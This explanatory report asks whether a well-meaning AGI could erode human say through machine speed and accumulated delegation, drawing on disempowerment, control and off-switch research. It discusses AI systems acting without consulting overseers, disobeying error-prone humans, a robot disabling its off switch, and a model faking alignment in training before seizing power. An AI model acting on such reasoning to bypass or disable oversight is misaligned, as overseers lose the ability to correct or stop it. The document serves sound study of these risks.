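# Could a Well-Meaning AGI Permanently Reduce Humanity's Say in Its Own Future?

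## What is the worry about an AI that means well?

Most research on the dangers of advanced AI concerns systems that pursue the wrong goals or people who misuse capable systems. A smaller body of research concerns how an AI with good goals could still leave people with no real say in their own future. People would lose that say because of how fast the system works and how much they hand over to it, and this could happen while nearly everyone's life improved.

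In a hypothetical case, a government asks a very capable AI to repair a failing national health service. Within a week the AI has rewritten the payment rules for hospitals, the staffing plans, the drug contracts and the order in which patients are treated, and the government puts all of it into force. Waiting lists shrink and fewer infants die. Three years later, a newly elected parliament wants to reopen some small rural hospitals because voters want care near home, even if the service becomes less efficient. Officials find that the payments depend on the staffing plans, which depend on the drug contracts, which depend on forecasts that nobody in the ministry can reproduce, so they can't tell parliament what the reopening would disrupt. The AI could, and would answer honestly, but parliament would then be choosing from a list the AI had drawn up, even though nobody had lied, disobeyed an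 order or seized anything.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person or organisation in almost every field. An AI that could redesign a health service in a week would probably fall between the two.

A benevolent AI, also called a value-aligned AI, has goals of its own that are good for people. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its users or operators want. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the usual definition on the podcast AXRP (2021): "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". The two properties often go together, but an AI can have one without the other. If a health minister wants to hide a hospital scandal, an intent-aligned AI helps, while a benevolent one may refuse. The AI in the invented case has both properties,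 which is why neither seems to offer protection.

Human agency is people's ability to choose among real options and to bring about what they choose. Human relevance is the degree to which events in the world depend on people's decisions. A patient in the new health service may have plenty of agency, with good health and a choice of doctors and treatments, while no human decision affects how the service runs. Disempowerment is a loss of agency or relevance, whether or not people's welfare falls.

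Deliberation is how people, alone or together, work out what they want and decide on it. A parliamentary inquiry is deliberation, and so is a family's long argument about whether a grandmother should move into a care home. Deliberation is slow partly because people often do not know what they want until they have gone through it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whereas writers on AI usually take "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain the AI. Under the paper's definition, control has four requirements. People must be able to set and later reset goals, they must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, they must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of the system they rely on must serve compatible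 goals. The redesigned health service does well on compatibility, since every part of it serves patients, but it does badly on resetting because parliament has a new goal and no means of its own to pursue it. The paper adds that people can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it, and can lose it to systems far below superintelligence.

Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021) the objection that humanity cannot lose control because it never had it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks people now steer history together, but it is weaker against the claim that humanity could have less control than it has now. Elections, strikes and newspaper campaigns change health services today, if clumsily, but they would change very little in the invented case.

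### The argument in five steps

The worry can take the form of an argument with five steps.

1. The AI acts much faster than people deliberate. It can finish redesigning an institution before a legislature has scheduled its first hearing.
2. It has reasons not to wait. Each month of consultation costs lives that the AI could save, and a system that cares about people gives weight to those lives.
3. Its decisions accumulate. Hardly any of them takes much out of human hands, but each makes the next a little harder for people to make without help.
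4. People cannot undo the result. By the time they want their say back, they lack the knowledge, the institutions or the alternatives that they would need to recover it.
5. The result is bad even if people are comfortable.

The sections that follow test these steps one by one before turning to the safeguards.

The claims about speed, waiting, accumulation and irreversibility are predictions that evidence can bear on, but no experiment will settle whether the result is bad, because that is a value judgement. The argument also needs several of these predictions to be true at once, which is easy to miss when someone tells it as a story. The AI's speed would displace nobody if it always waited for a human decision. And if people could reverse the accumulated decisions whenever they liked, they would only have delegated a lot of work, as patients do to surgeons.

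*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic means of restoring it. The paper notes that this could coexist with survival and material prosperity. It describes a route in which consequential authority passes to AI, human agency erodes, and the means of reversing the change disappear. Delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective rights to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

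By that standard, the invented country is in trouble but not yet lost. Parliament keeps its legal right to decide, but it has no replacement ready, and its ministry can no longer revise what it runs. Someone arguing that this is permanent would have to show that the country could not train new planners and rebuild the service over ten years, even if it accepted worse health in the meantime. The argument also needs the same thing to happen across many institutions, because one country's hospitals don't determine civilisation's long-term course. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each link in such a chain needs its own empirical or theoretical support. Their framework is conceptual and does not put a probability on the outcome.

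### Bad goals, bad users and seized power

The more familiar fear is of an AI with bad goals. Christiano's stock example is a system that wants the long-run future to contain many paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews more detailed versions. In one, a model fakes good behaviour during training so that people will trust and deploy it, then later seizes power to control its own rewards permanently. The review also covers work by Dung (2025), who argues from four premises that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Better goals would fix the problem in scenarios like these, but a benevolent AI already has them. Looking for deception wouldn't help with the health-service AI either, since it has not deceived anyone.

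Misuse is a separate danger, in which the AI may work just as its operator intends. A small group could use obedient systems to take power over everyone else. That would be a disaster for nearly all people, but some people would still decide what happens, whereas in the health case no human does, not even the minister who gave the order.

This worry also differs from takeover. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He mentions but sets aside another route to disempowerment, in which people deploy AI in so many settings that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or meaningfully shape. The health service is a small example of this second route, since people gave the power away for good reasons and would probably do so again.

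These categories can overlap. A benevolent AI might conclude that people would be better off if it took charge by force, and a company might call its product benevolent while using it to entrench its own power. The worry about a well-meaning AI still deserves separate study because it would remain even if researchers learned to give AI good goals and governments prevented every coup.

### Which kinds of disempowerment could a benevolent AI cause?

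Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. For most of his paper, he assumes that the AI's goals include no respect for human flourishing, so his conclusions do not carry over unchanged to a benevolent AI. His definitions still apply, but the worry about a benevolent AI is different for each form.

Domination is illegitimate power over people. Having power over people means being able to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and some power of this kind is harmless. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the players' training and positions with their consent and for the good of their careers. A benevolent AI resembles the coach, although players can leave a team. On one view that Bales takes from Allen, power over people is domination unless its holder uses it for their benefit, so a benevolent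 AI would not dominate people. Bales also recognises a wider sense of domination, in which people are dominated if another can interfere with them at will, even if it never does. An AI that runs a country's hospitals and economy has that power however kind it is, unless something other than its own goodwill restrains it. Robert Sparrow, whom Bales cites, argues that people should want to avoid domination even when the power is never used. Bales suggests that AI systems that care about human flourishing might avoid dominating people by building institutions that limit their own power.

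Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to make a good life for themselves, with food, shelter, friendships and meaningful things to do. In Bales's scenarios, it comes mostly from AI systems with such large-scale goals that they take the resources people live on or make people work as much as possible. A benevolent AI has no such motive, so this is the form it is least likely to cause. But it could still cause incapacitation if it had a narrow idea of what is good for people. If it valued safety and comfort but not people making their own lives, it could supply the food, shelter and friendships on Bales's list but leave people without meaningful things to do.

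The remaining form of loss is disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Under Bales's definition, no human influence remains, whether through democratic consultation or the whims of a single dictator. Good intentions give little protection against this. Bales describes a future in which AI systems with some concern for human flourishing and autonomy leave people most of the Earth, but build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy in which people have no say. He grants that some would not call this disempowerment, since people could still run a flourishing society of their own. He also notes that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to. The health case fits that pattern. The five-step argument depends mainly on this form of loss.

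Bales finds that the case for radical disempowerment by takeover rests on strong claims, which he regards as speculative. The AI's goals must extend over long times and large scales. For some routes, the AI must also be strong enough to overpower people yet still need their labour or fear their resistance, and force must serve it better than trade. The argument about a benevolent AI does not require the AI to fear people, use force or seek resources. It does share one claim on Bales's list, that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems, which is easier to believe than the rest. But it adds the claim that people could not get that power back, which may be just as hard to support as the claims it drops.

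### Where the idea comes from

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands ..." (1947) is an early fictional version of this worry. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in an American town and offer their services free of charge. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They replace the police and the bank tellers, and then forbid anything that might hurt anyone. People who resist undergo brain surgery that makes them happy. The inventor, Sledge, built the humanoids after one of his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he designed them so that no human could exploit them. When he sees what they have become, that protection keeps him from stopping them. At the end of the story, the hero, Underhill, sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

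Williamson later said the story grew from his feeling, just after the atomic bomb, that inventions made with the best intentions might turn out disastrously. The story is a parable, not evidence, and its humanoids are cruder than the AI in the five-step argument because they coerce people and follow one rigid rule about harm. The part of the story that has lasted is Sledge's design choice, in which a safeguard against bad users became an obstacle to anyone trying to correct the humanoids.

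The best-known remark on the subject comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about an early robot, quotes him as saying that once computers got control people might never get it back, and adding, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky was not discussing a benevolent machine, since the remark follows a passage about a computer that ranks its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. The article's forecasts should be treated with caution, because it also quotes Minsky predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Its discussion of dependence holds up better. Darrach reports that AI experts expected economic planners to gradually delegate nearly complete control to computers as the economy grew too complex for them. Asked why people could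 not simply unplug an out-of-control system, Minsky compared switching off a computer that runs a country's economy to cutting off the country's food supply.

Technical safety research later concentrated on how to specify goals and how to keep a system from learning the wrong ones. Attention to human agency itself grew in the 2020s. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argued in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that building AI to do what people intend is not enough to protect their agency. In 2025, Kulveit and co-authors described how people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki now list permanent disempowerment alongside extinction and the collapse of civilisation as an outcome that needs its own explanation. Most of this work leaves open whether the AI's own goals are good. A system with good goals is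 the hardest case, because people would have few reasons to refuse its help.

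## How does machine speed reduce people's say?

The five-step argument begins with an AI that acts much faster than people deliberate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, treats speed as a danger in its own right in an unfinished wiki page, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, who wrote the page, compare the problem to a car's stopping distance. A car keeps moving while its driver reacts, so even perfect brakes can't help a driver who has no time to press them. Their argument has four premises.

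1. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people less able to control what happens, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could move so fast that human involvement becomes negligible.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by their standards.

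The argument depends mostly on the claim that control takes time. People keep themselves safe by noticing problems while they are small, adjusting, preparing for what they foresee, and understanding a situation before they respond. Each of these takes time, however good the tools. The final premise is weaker when the AI is benevolent, since a system with good goals might produce a good future without anyone's involvement. In that case, the worry depends only on the first three premises and a separate judgement that losing one's say is bad.

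AI Impacts distinguishes four kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, as in the redesigned health service. New AI systems may arrive faster than comparable technologies did in the past. AI may produce other inventions, such as weapons, unusually fast, and technological change may alter society more quickly than before. People lose something different in each case. For example, a ministry loses the time to check the decisions of a fast-acting AI, and legislators lose the time to learn from one system when the next arrives quickly. AI Impacts quotes Joe Carlsmith (2021) on the danger that researchers and policymakers will have less time to absorb the first serious warnings if highly capable AI agents follow soon after.

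In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse describe a scenario in which AI packs a century of technological progress into a decade. A parliament would face fifty years' worth of new technology in a five-year term, and a two-year public inquiry would report after twenty years' worth of change. People would have less time to deliberate even if every AI system waited for approval, because the inventions themselves would raise political questions. Hard questions would not necessarily multiply tenfold, though, since many inventions need no new law.

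### Too slow, or just worse?

People could also lose control because AI makes better decisions than they do. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) has five premises. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand them most decisions where competence matters. The systems can also take over decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they are skilled enough to manipulate the situation. Once AI makes most decisions, people lose control of the future, and it then goes badly by human values.

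The argument from speed overlaps with the argument from inferiority, because the page on inferiority counts speed as one form of superiority, along with quality of thought and low cost. The two arguments differ in extreme cases. If an AI made decisions no better than a competent official's but fifty times faster, the official couldn't keep up. An AI with far better judgement that worked at a human pace would leave people time to study its advice, argue about it and reject it, though they might still nearly always follow it. A benevolent AI would presumably not manipulate people to gain control of decisions, so the premise about manipulation doesn't apply to it. People could still delegate decisions voluntarily, and speed gives them another reason to do so.

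### The slow chief executive

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, illustrates the gap between human and machine speed in *Control Inversion* (2025). He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth the rate of her rapidly expanding company.

If she takes a week off, fifty weeks pass for the company, nearly a year. An hour's meeting takes fifty company hours, which is more than a normal working week. Almost seventeen company days pass while she sleeps for eight hours. A board that met every three months would meet once every twelve and a half company years.

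She can still approve proposals. But if her staff send up one major proposal per company week, she receives fifty a week, or ten every working day. That leaves her less than an hour for each, so she will be reading summaries written by her staff.

Machine speed makes it harder for people to correct decisions in time. Suppose a woman runs a company whose staff do fifty days of work in each of her days. She notices a mistake, spends two days asking about it and then orders a change. By then the staff have spent a hundred working days signing contracts and hiring people based on the original decision, so her order may no longer be right. A veto works better if the company has to stop until she answers, but it then loses fifty days of work for every day she spends thinking. If the company can continue while she decides, her veto may come too late for the same reason as her correction.

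Aguirre holds that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Speed weakens some of these powers more than others. People need time whenever they try to understand the system or override a decision, but they can set boundaries in advance and press a stop button without reading anything first. A system that works much faster than people therefore leaves them mainly with these two blunter powers.

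The analogy combines limited information, a difference in speed and a divergence of goals, and a well-meaning AI removes only the last. Aguirre argues that even if a superintelligence were perfectly aligned, human control of it would be impossible or meaningless, because the gaps in speed, complexity and depth of thought would remain. The factor of fifty is an illustration, though, and nobody has measured such a gap for an AI that runs an institution.

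Companies have long had ways to manage more work than a chief executive can follow, but not a difference in speed between her and the company. A company with 50,000 employees does 50,000 hours of work for every hour of its chief executive's. She copes because the managers beneath her work at her pace. They can take a week to think when she can, and a quarter's news takes three months to arrive. In Aguirre's company the managers run at the company's speed too, so nobody who works at the chief executive's pace can stand in for her.

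Competition gives leaders a reason to rely on AGI for decisions. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre describes a chief executive whose rivals use AGI to make faster and better decisions. She adopts it too, sees it get results by means she cannot follow, and repeatedly finds its advice good. He asks at what point her role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". The passage is a prediction, and Aguirre is arguing for a halt to the race to AGI. But the scenario does not depend on the AI having bad goals, and he calls it the more positive version of losing control.

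### When does review become a formality?

A simple ratio shows when review stops meaning much:

review ratio = decisions that people can properly review ÷ decisions made

Suppose a ministry has ten officials who each spend 100 hours a month on review, and a proper review takes five hours. Together they can review 200 decisions a month. If the AI makes 200, the ratio of review capacity to decisions is 1, and the officials can review them all. If it makes 2,000, the ratio is 0.1. The ministry can then let nine in ten decisions through unread, spend half an hour on each instead of five, or let a backlog grow by 1,800 decisions a month. The half-hour option makes review nominal, because officials still sign every decision but don't have time to review it properly.

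The ratio's main weakness is that it treats all decisions alike. Nobody needs to review every ambulance dispatch. If only 50 of the 2,000 decisions matter much, the same officials have four times the capacity they need for those, and they can sample the rest. A random sample of 200 decisions gives nearly as good an estimate of the error rate in two million as in 2,000. So a low ratio does harm mainly when there are also too many important decisions to review, or when officials cannot tell which decisions are important without asking the AI. Officials can use a sample to estimate how often the system makes mistakes, but not to tell whether a long run of correct decisions is changing the health service in ways voters would not have chosen.

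A software company has already been through a mild version of this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have become part of a program's code, normally after a colleague has checked them. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers took up AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare each one's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues whose use had not changed.

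The company achieved its doubling after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI may not account for all of that gain. The researchers prefer an estimate that AI use increased a developer's output to about 1.5 times what it would have been, and stricter comparisons gave smaller effects. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. Total volume increased to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers increased to 1.5 times, so the average reviewer's load doubled. If each reviewer's capacity stayed constant, the company's review ratio fell by about half.

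| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The firm did all three things the imaginary ministry could do. It let more changes through without a human reader. Its reviewers skimmed, with the typical reviewer still commenting on about three pull requests a month but approving roughly twice as many without comment. A queue also formed. Before the surge, 90% of changes that received a commented review were merged within about 63 hours of the first draft. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review, since its reviewers had not become faster.

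Judging from these figures, the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The code apparently did not get worse, or at least not suddenly. The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse declined slightly, and authors did not spend disproportionately more time on fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss slower kinds of damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The measures also don't capture people's say in what gets built, because engineers reverse a change when it breaks something, not when they would have preferred a different product.

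This evidence comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets and every reason to succeed, and the researchers describe the trends in review but don't claim to have isolated the cause. The company's managers also chose the arrangement. They could have required a written human comment on every change and accepted the delay. The case therefore shows people giving up a check when machines outpaced it, though they still had the power to keep it.

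Automated review can replace part of what they gave up. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. When AI reviewers raised points that the human reviewers had not, 81.8% of those points were correct. Three AI reviewers together criticised 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. They also repeated one another more than people did (20.9% overlap against 3.4%), so a tenth AI reviewer would probably add less than a tenth person. The study recommends using AI to supplement a human panel, not replace it.

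Machine speed may reduce people's say in academic publishing. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle, and predicts that AI will eventually both write and review papers. If that happened, scholars might still get reliable papers, but they would have much less influence over what counts as a good one.

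### Deliberation as a cost

The software company reduced human review because it slowed the work. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, predicts that governments will do the same with deliberation once AI systems can allocate resources at machine speed, because human judgement will look like a bottleneck. Officials who deliberate less get worse at it and become less able to challenge the AI, which makes the next round of delegation more sensible than the last. People keep their votes and formal authority throughout.

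"Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI-run information systems encourage it by amplifying whatever provokes the most emotion. Governments then devote their money and best analysts to emergencies and lose the ability to plan ahead. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep serving the values they were first given, even after people have changed their minds. A benevolent AI would have no motive to amplify outrage, so part of this account does not apply to it, but the pressure to save time still does.

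Sahoo expresses the loss of ability in an equation. Let C be people's capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations, and D the share of decisions that they delegate. Then each year

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − αU)

where U is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 if people use it. Sahoo sets δ, the erosion from delegation, at 0.08 and α, the erosion from disuse, at 0.09. An institution that delegated everything and never practised would therefore lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and half of it in under four years. With these values, Sahoo's simulations pass the point where recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years. With the slowest erosion he tries, it takes 40 to 50 years, and with the fastest 8 to 12.

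The common endpoint follows from the form of the equation, though he presents it as a sign that the result is robust. The term in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity can never rise. The equation has no term for hiring, training or relearning. Any constant level of delegation above zero will drive capacity towards nothing, whatever the rates. The model is a fair guide to how long a decline would take if nobody intervened, but it gives no reason to expect that people wouldn't intervene.

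The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo finds that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. Most of those years came before capable AI, so the figures are relevant to the neglect of prevention but hardly to machine speed. Sahoo also describes the change as a drop from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which cannot be right because the federal budget is trillions of dollars.

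The claim about costs is still plausible without the model, but it doesn't apply to every institution. Jury trials and repeated parliamentary debates are slow and expensive, but institutions keep them because people value them for more than their output. Deliberation is at risk mainly where an institution treats it only as a delay, as a firm that measures merged pull requests is likely to do. Sahoo proposes tracking the ratio between the time people take to decide and the time an AI takes to recommend, which would help show where this is happening. A ministry could measure this ratio, which corresponds to the chief executive's factor of fifty.

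### What slows an AI down

Many processes take just as long however fast an AI thinks. A trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years, and an AI cannot make concrete set or a child grow up any sooner. If planning takes a fifth of the time needed for a new hospital and construction takes the rest, an AI that plans fifty times faster shortens the project by only about 20%. For a new payment rule, where drafting and paperwork might take nine-tenths of the time, the same AI would finish more than eight times faster. The argument that machine speed reduces people's say is therefore much stronger for software, finance and regulation than for anything that people have to build or test.

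Physical delay also gives people a chance to object. If a hospital takes four years to build, voters have four years to stop it. But an AI can plan a thousand hospitals at once, and people may not have time to read all the plans, even if construction is slow. The law slows an AI in a similar way, through consultation periods, notice periods and appeals. Legislators can remove these delays, and they will be tempted to shorten them if they see deliberation as a burden.

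AI Impacts lists five counterarguments to its own argument. One is that AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have. The software company's experience gives this some support, because even with every advantage it took ten months to double its output, far short of a fiftyfold increase. But its engineers were still directing the tools, and the figures stop in April 2026. Another counterargument is that AI will speed up not only problems but also their detection and the response to them. This is a good answer to the fear of disaster but a weaker one to the fear of losing one's say, because the response might also come from machines, unless AI helps people deliberate faster.

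Two more of the page's counterarguments apply better to existential catastrophe than to disempowerment. The first is that it is unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to civilisation's survival. That matters less here, since steering is what people stand to lose. The second is that a claim about an event as rare as the destruction of humanity carries a high burden of proof. Disempowerment in a single institution is a far less extraordinary claim, though anyone who says the loss would be permanent and worldwide takes on much the same burden.

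The remaining counterargument, which is harder to dismiss, is that the same reasoning would have counted against many earlier technologies and does not seem to distinguish the ones that deserved concern. Telegraphs and computerised trading both moved faster than governments could deliberate, but people went on setting the rules, despite accidents such as the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Similarly, people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" for them (see the page on inferiority).

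People have stayed in charge of fast tools by keeping the higher-level decisions for themselves. Anti-lock brakes make many decisions a second, but the driver still decides where to go. In a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI, one writer predicts that AI will make tactical choices in battle, much as Waymo's driverless cars already make second-by-second driving choices, while generals decide where to fight and what to attack. A reader replies that this assumes AI's intelligence will stop short of what the generals' decisions require. By definition, an AGI can match people at nearly all intellectual work, so it could choose the targets too.

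Owners might keep the strategic decisions even when an AI would make them better, but whether they can in practice depends on how many there are. A cabinet that has to settle a dozen large questions a year about its health service can do so at its own pace, even if the AI makes millions of smaller choices. If the AI's speed also raises the number of large questions to six hundred a year, the cabinet is in the same position as the slow chief executive, except that it has no higher level to move up to.

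## Would an AI that means well not wait for people to decide?

A cabinet that faced six hundred large questions a year would lose nothing if the AI waited for the ministers to settle each one. Many people would expect a well-meaning AI to do this, and their reason is the strongest objection to the five-step argument. People value having a say in their own future, and an AI whose goals are good for people must care about what they value, so it would protect their say. An AI that failed to do so would not be benevolent, and would be an example of the familiar danger of AI with bad goals.

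The health-service case looks weak in this light because it seems to require an AI that understands drug contracts very well but politics hardly at all. An AI able to redesign the service in a week would have foreseen that officials would lose track of how its parts fitted together. It would also have known that people resent even good decisions made without consulting them. It could have kept the payment rules simple enough for the ministry to follow, trained human planners, and left the rural hospitals open until voters had considered the matter.

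The objection is right that an AI that gives no weight to people's say does not mean well, since nearly everyone cares about having one. But people often trade their say away. They sign contracts without reading them, let the anaesthetist choose the anaesthetic, and stay at home on election day. An AI that shared their values would also be willing to make that trade, and would sometimes judge that a human decision was not worth waiting for.

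A well-meaning AI could also care slightly too little about human agency. If it cared a great deal about health and happiness, it would still seem benevolent to most people. This risk is one reason for proposals to make human agency a separate objective. If "benevolent" describes only an AI that gets the balance exactly right, the objection no longer shows that the AIs people actually build will wait. How long a benevolent AI would wait depends on what it gains and loses by waiting.

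### Why an unsure AI asks first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the gain mathematically. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her, U, may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, which yields U
- announce the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off
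- switch itself off, which yields 0

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty as an opening move by Nature, which draws the value of the action. The human knows the result and the robot does not. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot can therefore reason that if she lets it proceed, the action is good for her, and if she stops it, she has prevented a harm. Either way, it does at least as well by asking as by acting. When the robot expects the action to do more good than harm on average, the gain has a simple form:

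gain from asking = chance that the action is bad × average harm if it is bad

The gain from waiting for the human is never negative, and it is zero only if the robot is certain that the action is not harmful. This result depends on the human's choice giving the robot information about whether the action is harmful. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to wait for her.

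### What a cost of delay changes

The off-switch game leaves out what is lost while people deliberate. The numbers in this example are invented for this report. Suppose an action is worth +100 if people would endorse it and −200 if they would not, and people always judge correctly. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking people first subtracts 5 because of the delay.

In this example, an action is worth 100 if people would endorse it and −200 if they wouldn't, and asking first reduces the value by 5 because of the delay. If the AI is 95% confident that people would endorse the action, acting at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85. Asking first has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90, because people would block the action if they didn't endorse it, so the AI asks. At 99% confidence, acting at once is worth 97 and asking first is worth 94, so the AI acts without asking.

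| AI's confidence | Value if people would object | Act at once | Ask first, before delay cost | Gain from asking | With a delay cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −200 | 85 | 95 | 10 | asks |
| 99% | −200 | 97 | 99 | 2 | acts |
| 99% | −10,000 | −1 | 99 | 99 | asks |

In the last row, the bad outcome is so bad that acting without permission is worse than doing nothing, so the gain from asking is measured against doing nothing. That gain is 99, and the AI goes back to asking even though it is just as confident as before. It would keep asking until its confidence reached 99.95%.

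An AI that reasoned this way would consult people about possible catastrophes but act on many smaller matters without asking. Making consultation less burdensome would help, since a quick vote with a burden of only 1 would be worth holding even when the AI was 99% confident and the stakes were moderate.

So far, the AI in the example asks people only to avoid mistakes and places no value on their being asked for its own sake. The opening objection depends on that value being large enough. Suppose people value being asked at 4. At 99% confidence and moderate stakes, asking is then worth 2 + 4 = 6, which is more than the loss from delay, so the AI waits. If they value it at 2, asking is worth 4 and the AI acts without waiting. Whether a benevolent AI waits can therefore depend on how much people's say is worth in a single decision, and that may not be much.

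### When the AI no longer needs to ask

The gain from asking shrinks as the AI learns what people want. With moderate stakes, it falls from 10 when the AI is 95% confident to 2 at 99% and 0.2 at 99.9%. An AI that defers only because it is unsure has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute in which the problem arose. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised it as an objection to the approach of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and his centre at Berkeley. In the newsletter's comic example, an AI sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour,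 so it would welcome advice on that and treat protests about the paperclips as irrelevant.

Unlike that AI, a benevolent AI has learned the right thing, but it also loses its reason to consult people. In some ways its case is harder, because people who complained that it had stopped asking them could not point to a bad result.

Designers cannot easily fix this by keeping the AI unsure. The AI has reason to wait for a veto only if it can learn from the veto what people want, and learning makes it less unsure. Designers could instead program in more doubt than the evidence supports, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this made the robot less useful, and that the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. They also note that the veto is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might do better to disable its off switch, study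 people another way and then decide for itself.

Even an AI that knew people's wishes perfectly would have some reason to listen to them, because they might know a fact it had missed. Villagers might know, for instance, that the road to the nearest large hospital floods every winter. This reason also weakens as the AI learns more about the world. A more durable reason is that people's wishes change, so an AI can't finish learning what they want while they are still deciding.

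### When people make mistakes

People also misjudge things, which makes their veto less valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot tell whether the car is doing it well. If the AI's belief about an action's value follows a bell curve, they show that

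gain from asking = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here μ is the AI's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance around that estimate, which measures the AI's uncertainty. S is how sharply people's approval rises with the action's true value, and C is the chance that they overrule the AI's best guess. The first term is what the AI gains from people's judgement, and the second is what it would lose if they overruled it at random. An AI therefore has nothing to gain by asking its overseers if it is confident and they are easily confused.

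Even a small rate of human error can change whether the AI asks first. In the invented example, suppose people wrongly block 5% of good actions and wrongly allow 5% of bad ones. If the AI is 95% confident and the stakes are moderate, the gain from asking drops from 10 to 4.75. That is slightly less than the loss from delay, so the AI now acts without asking. At 99% confidence, asking would make things worse even if it took no time.

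*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer relationship, in which a human gives a series of orders and a robot decides each time whether to follow them. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot infers her preferences from her orders, some of which may be mistaken. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never errs. If she does err, a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve her better.

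They also ran simulations in which the robot chose among ten actions in each round. It grew less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best action. The more error-prone the human was, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying her, although it took longer to learn what she wanted.

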